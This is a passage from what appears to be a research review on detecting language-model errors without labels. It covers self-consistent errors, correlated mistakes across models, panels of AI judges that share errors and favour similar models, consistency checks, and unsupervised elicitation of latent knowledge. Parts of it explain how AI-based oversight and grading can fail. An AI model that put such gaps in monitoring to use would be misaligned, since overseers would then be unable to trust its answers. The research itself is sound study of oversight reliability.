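| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe with SciQ labels | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with TriviaQA labels | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model probe with SciQ labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Cross-model probe with TriviaQA labels | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If every such error has zero entropy, a right answer can't have lower entropy, and it has higher entropy whenever its own samples vary. With 92% of right answers at zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.46. The drops for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't compare samples. Even asking the model whether its answer is true works less well on the errors it repeats.

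The cross-model probe in the last two rows uses a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. Another probe learns to recognise errors from the second model's hidden states, and the final score is

(1 − λ) s₁ + λ s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores from the two probes. Tan and colleagues set λ by trying values on labelled validation data. When Qwen2.5-72B read the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, which means that the smaller model's own hidden states added nothing. The method needs labels for training, so it is not label-free, but the last row shows that labels from a different dataset can still help.

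A second model can help because models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure covers a single pair of models, and Llama-3.1-70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B and probably makes fewer errors. Two models of similar strength might share more errors.

Newer models also repeat many of their errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and compared the answers. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

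Consistency still helped to predict errors. Answers with consistency above the 0.8 threshold were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 34% for those below it. But 90% of all answers were above the threshold, so most of the errors were too. Requiring perfect consistency would have reduced the undetected errors only from 5.2% to 5.05% of all answers.

### Associations in the training data

Tan and colleagues leave the causes of repeated errors open. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested one possible cause, misleading associations in the training data. They invented profiles for 20,000 people and trained small models on some of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, detectors based on entropy, perplexity and hidden states became much worse at finding false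 answers. Strong associations also made models worse at recalling facts and at indicating that a person was unfamiliar. Increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not fix this.

A well-calibrated model can still repeat wrong answers. Suppose 90% of people with a certain surname come from one city, and the model has no other information about them. It will give that city as the answer for everyone with the surname, with a confidence of about 0.9. One answer in ten will be wrong, but the wrong answers will have the same confidence and the same agreement among samples as the correct ones.

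Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on real factual questions, where they could not control the associations. Models including GPT-5 gave more consistent answers when the people and places in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. In two open models, errors were also harder to detect on those questions. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the controlled experiment.

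### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Written reasoning makes models more accurate, but Althoubi found that the errors that remain are more alike. To isolate this effect, Althoubi used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning on or off from the same weights (the numbers fixed during training). Comparing an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model can't isolate it, because the two usually differ in training and often in size. The eight setups in the full study are the two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off, two Olmo models with reasoning, and two Gemma models without. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks in each setup, for a total of 74,944 samples.

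To measure how alike a model's errors are, Althoubi uses the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, then

C = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / [ n (n − 1) ]

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose all eight samples are wrong, with five saying 26, two saying 14 and one saying 30. Then C = (5×4 + 2×1 + 1×0) / (8×7) = 22/56, or 0.39. If seven say 26 and one says 14, C rises to 42/56, or 0.75. Eight identical answers give 1, and eight different ones give 0. The table shows the average over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

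| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise by chance about once in a thousand times. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only two models. Four of the ten differences are also too uncertain individually to rule out zero, so the evidence for an effect is the consistent direction of the differences.

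The two modes also get different questions wrong. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong samples on 117 questions with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on, and the model may repeat a wrong answer on those 25 simply because they are harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. AMC with the 32B model had shown the largest rise, but Althoubi dropped it because it had only seven such questions. The index still rose in all nine other comparisons, by a median of 0.12.

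More uniform errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions where this matters. Variety among wrong answers can affect the result mainly when fewer than half the samples are right, because the right answer wins whenever most samples are right. On average over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right for 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. These shares overstate how often variety matters, because they include questions with no right sample, which no vote can get right.

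The two effects roughly cancel out, so voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. When one to three of the eight samples were right, the vote was correct 9.8% of the time for the reasoning setups and 14.4% for those without reasoning. More uniform errors in the reasoning setups would produce a difference in this direction, but it could be due to chance.

Agreement also became a slightly weaker signal when reasoning was on. Across the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model, although it rose on some individual benchmarks.

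Because the weights are the same, differences in size or training data can't explain these results. But both modes come from a model trained to reason, so the comparison doesn't measure how reasoning training affects errors. It also doesn't show why different lines of reasoning end in the same mistake. Reasoning could change how strongly a bias towards certain option letters affects the answer, so keeping the weights and options fixed doesn't rule out such a bias, although Althoubi argues that it does. The maths benchmarks, which have no options, are better evidence on this point. The same-weights comparison covers one model family, with only eight samples per question, and its results may not hold for larger models.

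### Weighting votes by confidence

If agreement is a poor guide, giving confident samples more influence might help. In a confidence-weighted vote, each sample counts in proportion to its confidence, and the answer with the largest total wins. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes this method to reduce the number of samples needed, and gets the confidence scores by having the model rate each of its own lines of reasoning.

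Althoubi found no significant gain from such weighting in any of 280 tests after correcting for the number of tests. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, but chance alone would produce up to 14 on average.

The weights rarely change the result. For example, suppose five of eight samples give one answer and three give another. The three can win only if their average weight is more than 5/3 that of the five. If the five have an average confidence of 0.9, the three would need an average above 1.5, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

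Discarding samples can change accuracy more than weighting their votes does. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 512 samples per question from three reasoning models on competition maths and graduate-level science. They computed a confidence score for each token, which is high when the model puts most of the probability on one option. Weighting each response's vote by its average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark in their main comparison.

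Fu and colleagues also tried keeping only the 10% of samples with the highest confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose in 11 combinations and fell in three, with changes between −4.0 and +14.3 points and an average gain of about 2.3. The largest gain came from a contest with 30 problems, so it means about four more problems solved. They attribute the losses to models that are overconfident on problems they get wrong. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Althoubi did not test filtering and used only eight samples, a tenth of which is less than one.

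Later results are mixed:

- *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that methods like Fu and colleagues' barely changed the majority vote with 128 samples, except when they discarded 90% of them.
- In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence reached 79.05% on TriviaQA with a weighted vote over 16 samples, compared with 78.59% for a plain vote. Picking the single most confident sample gave 77.75%.
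- *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a gain of 5.4% over plain voting from weights that reflect how confidence changes during a response.

Weighting may therefore help when some samples are right and the signal suits the model, but it can't correct a self-consistent error, because every sample gives the same wrong answer.

### Answer probability and length

Changing the configuration can also reverse how a signal relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts from six signals whether an answer is right. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient of the answer's log-probability was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. With reasoning on, if two samples matched on the other five signals, the one with the higher answer probability was more likely to be wrong. The probability may mostly reflect how firmly the reasoning had settled the answer. The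 sign changed only for this model. The coefficient for Qwen3-32B was negative in both modes, and Althoubi gives no margins of error for these figures.

Response length was a stronger signal. Shorter responses were more likely to be right, probably because models write more on problems that are hard for them. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 in the eight setups, and it worked about as well without reasoning as with it. On multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.80. Some other signals may only reflect length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

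Length also transferred poorly from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks. In all eight setups, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on those four combined. Other studies also found that how well length works depends on the task. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. Length had an AUROC of 0.51 on factual questions and 0.68 on grade-school maths, and agreement among five samples did better on both. *U-Space* (2026) reports that wrong answers had longer reasoning on all four of its benchmarks, but that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

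A shorter average response is weak evidence that one configuration is more accurate than another, because a template that asks for brief answers shortens right and wrong responses alike.

On the four benchmarks that Althoubi had not used for fitting, the six-signal formula was on average no better than agreement alone. The formula was also less well calibrated when applied to a different model family from the one it was fitted on. A version fitted on Gemma ranked Olmo's answers almost as well as one fitted on Olmo (an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.87), but its calibration error was 0.34 instead of 0.10.

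### How guessing limits a signal

On multiple-choice questions, some right answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from unlucky ones. Althoubi calculates how much this limits AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess is right with probability c, the model's accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, and so

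K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but could only rank lucky guesses against wrong answers at chance. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

K/a + ½ (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable answers to GPQA Diamond, where c is 0.25. This gives K = 0.18, so about 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses and the AUROC ceiling is 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 for this model, which is still weak, but it is 0.13 below the ceiling, compared with 0.395 below 1.0.

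Agreement stayed below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of setup and multiple-choice benchmark. However, the formula assumes that all errors come from random guessing. A fixed misconception produces wrong answers without any lucky right ones. The true limit could therefore be higher for a model with many misconceptions, although agreement would still not reveal those errors.

### Selecting for uniform mistakes

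Repeated errors raise a configuration's score when confidence is used to choose between configurations. Suppose configurations A and B each answer ten questions. A gets six right on every sample, and on each of the other four, its most common wrong answer appears in 40% of samples. B gets five right on every sample, and on each of the other five, its most common wrong answer appears in 90% of samples. The average self-consistency is 0.76 for A and 0.95 for B, so choosing by self-consistency selects B, the less accurate configuration. The mutual information score can also fail this way, because more consistent errors lower the average entropy that it subtracts.

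Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 makes the model more accurate and its errors more uniform, and both changes raise self-consistency. Comparing the two modes by self-consistency might well identify the better one, but part of its higher score would come from repeated mistakes. Separating the two effects requires labels, because the collision index counts only wrong answers and labels are needed to identify them.

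In one study, models that scored higher on a related kind of consistency were more likely to repeat mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something that met a criterion, such as an example of a concept, and then to judge whether it did. They compared each model's consistency score with how often it reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on a medical exam benchmark, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

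The relationship held between models but not between concepts within one model, so the evidence for it comes from only ten models. The measure also differs from agreement among samples, and it may partly reflect a model's tendency to approve whatever it is shown. Still, choosing among these models by consistency would have tended to favour those that reproduced more of the confirmed mistakes.

Optimising for agreement increases this risk. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models by rewarding answers that matched the majority answer among the model's own samples. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 training steps as its responses converged on a single output. Only models with extra mathematical training beforehand improved without collapsing.

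Encouraging variety during training does not remove the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a method that encourages all answers equally can keep the right answer among the samples, but cannot move it ahead of a wrong majority. A prompt search that scores prompts by agreement carries the same risk, but it can't go as far wrong as training because it doesn't change the model's weights.

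## Wrong answers that different models share

When a model gives the same wrong answer on every sample, comparing its samples doesn't reveal the mistake, but a second model may answer differently. If a question has only one right answer and two models disagree on it, at least one is wrong, so a person without labels knows to check that question. This comparison misses any mistake that both models make, so a second model is less useful the more often different models are wrong in the same way.

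### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published multiple-choice results for 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

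With accuracy held constant, the rate was higher for models from the same developer, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. On Helm, accuracy made a larger difference than sharing a developer. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the rate was about 13.5 points higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two models of average accuracy. Part of this may be because accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, some of which have one especially tempting wrong option. The measure can't separate that from other causes.

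Two accurate models also agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and their answers are independent, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. They will choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (76 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.31. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their top answers. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though each model was compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.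 κ was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend.

Shared mistakes distort grading when one model marks another's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, other models got credit for wrong answers that matched the key and lost credit for right answers that didn't. This overrated models less accurate than the model that supplied the key, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the reference answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against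 41%). A judge from another family can therefore still favour a model that shares its mistakes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each sentence pair, and their majority label counted as correct. To measure how far two judges err together, each judge's wrong answers were scored 1 and right answers 0, and the two lists of scores were correlated. This error correlation averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges.

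If the errors of k judges all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Five judges with the same correlation would already give 1.95, and no number of them could give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

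The next table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation in which the judges keep their individual error rates but err independently. SNLI is similar to MNLI. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses.

| Task | Vote of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
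| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote never clearly beat the best judge, but finding the best judge requires labels. Without labels, the more relevant comparison is with a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, and the vote was 4.5 points better.

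Trusting a unanimous panel is the larger danger. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges made errors independently. Some of those items may be ambiguous, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people had agreed on a label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

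By the same formula, panels of ten people were each worth four to six independent judges. This comparison favours people because the correct label is defined as their own majority label, so a mistake that most of them make doesn't count as an error.

Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature hardly affected the correlation. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a single model's errors more alike. Weighting the judges didn't solve the problem either. Dawid and Skene's procedure, which assumes independent errors, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Across the four tasks, neither this procedure nor weighting judges by their accuracy, measured with labels, closed more than 11% of the gap between the vote and the simulation.

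### Questions that every model fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examines the limit on any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as voting or routing each question to a single model. If every model gets a question wrong, the method must get it wrong too. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the co-failure ceiling of 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

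Error correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. The table shows which of three models, A, B and C, are wrong on each of four questions in two invented cases.

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every error correlation is zero. But the ceiling is 75% in case 1 and 100% in case 2. A large panel can therefore have a lower ceiling than its pairwise correlations suggest. For 67 language models on MATH-500, a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail the same 2.3% of problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%.

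| Questions | Models | Best single model | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 67 | 83.6% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0 of 130 |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of what the models know, because even if all 52 guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a given question only about once in three million times. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed the same 10 of 79 GPQA questions. The MATH-500 count may be too high, because smaller reasoning models in Althoubi's study scored about 95% or more on that benchmark. Grading problems could account for some of the 17 shared failures.

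Even when at least one model answers a question correctly, a method for combining the models' answers may not pick the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the weaker models could often outvote the stronger ones. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points above the models' average accuracy of 74.6%. As with Kohli's panel, voting is a sensible default for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but someone who does know would get more accurate answers by using that model alone.

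Every model missed the same five of the 305 questions, and some of these failures came from the questions themselves. One question depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, and Manrique and colleagues describe another as ambiguous. A faulty reference answer also lowers the measured ceiling, although the models' shared answer may be right.

Chen also tried to exploit the differences between models with routers, which choose a model to answer each question. For 15 models on a mixture of easier benchmarks, a perfect router would have scored 96.7%, and the best single model scored 92.3%. A router trained on labelled questions closed about 9% of that gap, with an interval that included zero. GPT-5-mini, used as a router, picked the best overall model every time and so gained nothing.

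### The rate of false agreement

Error correlations, the effective number of judges and the co-failure ceiling all require labels to measure, so without labels they can't be used to find out how independent a panel is. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how much of the shared error between two models can be established from their outputs alone.

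They study the simple case in which two models each decide whether a claim is true. Take only the false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each model wrongly accepts. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share that both accept. Let E₁ and E₂ equal 1 when the respective model accepts a false claim and 0 otherwise. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

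FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is what correlation adds. FA can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because any false claim that both models accept is one the more accurate model accepts. The table shows the possibilities for error rates of 10% and 5% when the correlation isn't negative.

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed by disagreement |
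|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3, which is lower than the average in Kohli's panel, makes false agreement five times as common as it would be under independence. The second model then misses about half of the better model's errors.

### Logical consistency checks

Contradictions in a model's answers can reveal errors without labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests a model with related questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known rule. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. The table gives the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, when two older models forecast future events.

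| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A world-record time can't rise in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The same approach works on systems that no person can grade. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning, but it changed the program's score by more than 0.5 on about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions.

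Passing a check doesn't show that the answers are right, because a model can reject a true claim and accept its opposite without contradiction. A model that passes one check can also fail another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%. A prompt template chosen by a single check may therefore do well only on that check.

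### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues apply the negation check to two models. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and each model judges both claims separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a proven minimum for the false-agreement rate. This holds even if the models' errors are not independent.

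One pair consists of the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. In one example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim on ten of them. On six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor on the false-agreement rate is 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. On the other four, both models accept only the false claim. Someone without labels can't tell these four pairs from pairs on which both models are right.

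No calculation on the outputs can detect those four without a further assumption. Suppose both models accept only the true claim on the remaining 90 pairs. Both then accept the same single claim on 94 pairs. The outputs would be the same whether that claim was true or false on each of them, so they are compatible with any false-agreement rate from 6% to 100%.

The researchers tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on claims from five datasets, and could build opposite claims without labels for four of them. They first counted a model as accepting a claim if it gave "Yes" a probability above 0.5. The floor then accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, but much of this came from a bias towards "Yes", which leads a model to accept both claims in a pair. When the researchers raised the thresholds to remove the bias, the floor accounted for only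 30% to 78%. With the raised thresholds, and excluding a set of simple factual statements on which errors were rare, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, while the floor was only 2% to 11%.

The floor is therefore least informative for models that seldom contradict themselves, which are the ones people would most want to use. It also requires pairs of claims that are genuine opposites. "The film is funny" and "The film is sad" can both be true, so accepting both doesn't show an error. The models in this study judged fixed claims with any reasoning mode switched off, so the rates could differ when one model checks another's written work.

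### Reading activations and pairing families

A model's activations may contain information that its answer doesn't express. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes to recognise true claims from these activations. They compared pairs of probes with pairs of outputs, setting the thresholds so that each model's output and probe classified the same number of claims as true.

| | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | False agreement |
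|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first column, so the probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer. Their errors were not more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs. A second type of probe gave a similar result. The comparison also favours the probes, since they had labelled training data and the outputs did not.

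The probes' shared errors were also harder to prove. On three of the four datasets that pair claims with their opposites, the consistency floor accounted for only 5% to 39% of these errors. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers even when they are wrong.

People often pair models from different families so that their errors will be more independent. With the first type of probe, this lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Two of the five families each contained a single, less accurate model, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, false agreement with the second type was 8.4% both within and across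 families.

These differences are much smaller than those between individual pairs, whose false-agreement rates ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The pair with the lowest error correlation can also have a higher false-agreement rate than another pair. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, its rate was 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

Other studies also found that family is a weak guide to which models share mistakes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Manrique and colleagues report that models grouped by ability rather than by developer. But their measure includes agreement on right answers, and two models that are each right on 90% of questions must agree on at least 80%, so the grouping is poor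 evidence about shared mistakes.

Activations can also help identify which jointly accepted claims are false. A detector trained on labelled false agreements had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the datasets that supplied its training labels, but only about 0.64 on new ones. Ranking claims by the less confident of the two probes, which needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, gave 0.71 with the first type of probe and 0.77 with the second. The detector did no better with activations from both models than with those from the better model alone.

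### When a second model helped

A second model can be a useful check even if including it in a vote barely improves accuracy. It can expose an error just by disagreeing with the first model, whereas a vote also has to pick the right answer. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, two probes disagreed on about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on software tasks, describes a disagreement between two models that revealed a faulty code translation after it had passed its checks. The researchers had tried the second model only to save money, and its result differed on one unit of code. They treat agreement as weak evidence that code is correct and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should look at it. On a question with a single right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong, but two different pieces of code can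 both be correct.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that needs less compute. A second model reads the answer once, without writing its own, and the check measures how unlikely the answer is under that model's probabilities. On general knowledge, trivia and grade-school maths, this predicted correctness better than comparable measures of the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of the same size worked on knowledge questions if its architecture was different, while a stronger one helped more on open-ended trivia. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two could do better, but took ten to a hundred times as much compute, or more. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, which needs labels for training, also detected repeated errors that were missed using the first model's own activations.

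Combining different models can improve a vote when the models are about equally accurate. Chen compared three samples from the best model with one answer from each of three different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 among the repeated samples and 0.42 among the different models, and the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. The mixed group did better in all 60 splits of the data, but its gain on MATH-500 was only 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Many of the 455 possible groups of three from Chen's 15 models mixed strong and weak models. Across all 455 groups, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

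Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Over 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gain was larger when the two models' mistakes were less similar, and this relationship was weaker but still present after they adjusted for the difference in the models' accuracy. The evidence is correlational because nobody has a reliable way to make a model's mistakes less similar to another's without also changing its accuracy.

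## Getting answers from a model on questions nobody can check

The studies described so far hid known answers from a method and then used them to score it. But some questions have no known answers, such as whether a long program contains a hidden flaw or whether a research plan would work. Someone who asks a model such a question may be unable to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. A label-free method then has to produce the answers as well as choose the prompt.

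Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. They instead look for signs of truth in the model's activations, without using labels. Researchers now call this approach unsupervised elicitation. It relies on the pretrained model already representing the difference between true and false.

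### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for each.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
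3. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
4. Answer yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by always giving 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

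Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so a probe that gets every answer wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Swapping the answers doesn't change the mutual information score either. Burns and colleagues scored both directions and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose the direction that in principle doesn't need labels.

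On ten datasets and five models, the CCS probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made each answer equally common, and probes trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the choice of prompt as asking directly. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This encouraging result comes from a single model, because most of the others were not misled by the wrong answers.

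### Features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can have a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, so it never contradicts itself. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth, though the proof doesn't show that training would find this probe or that a simple probe could compute the property.

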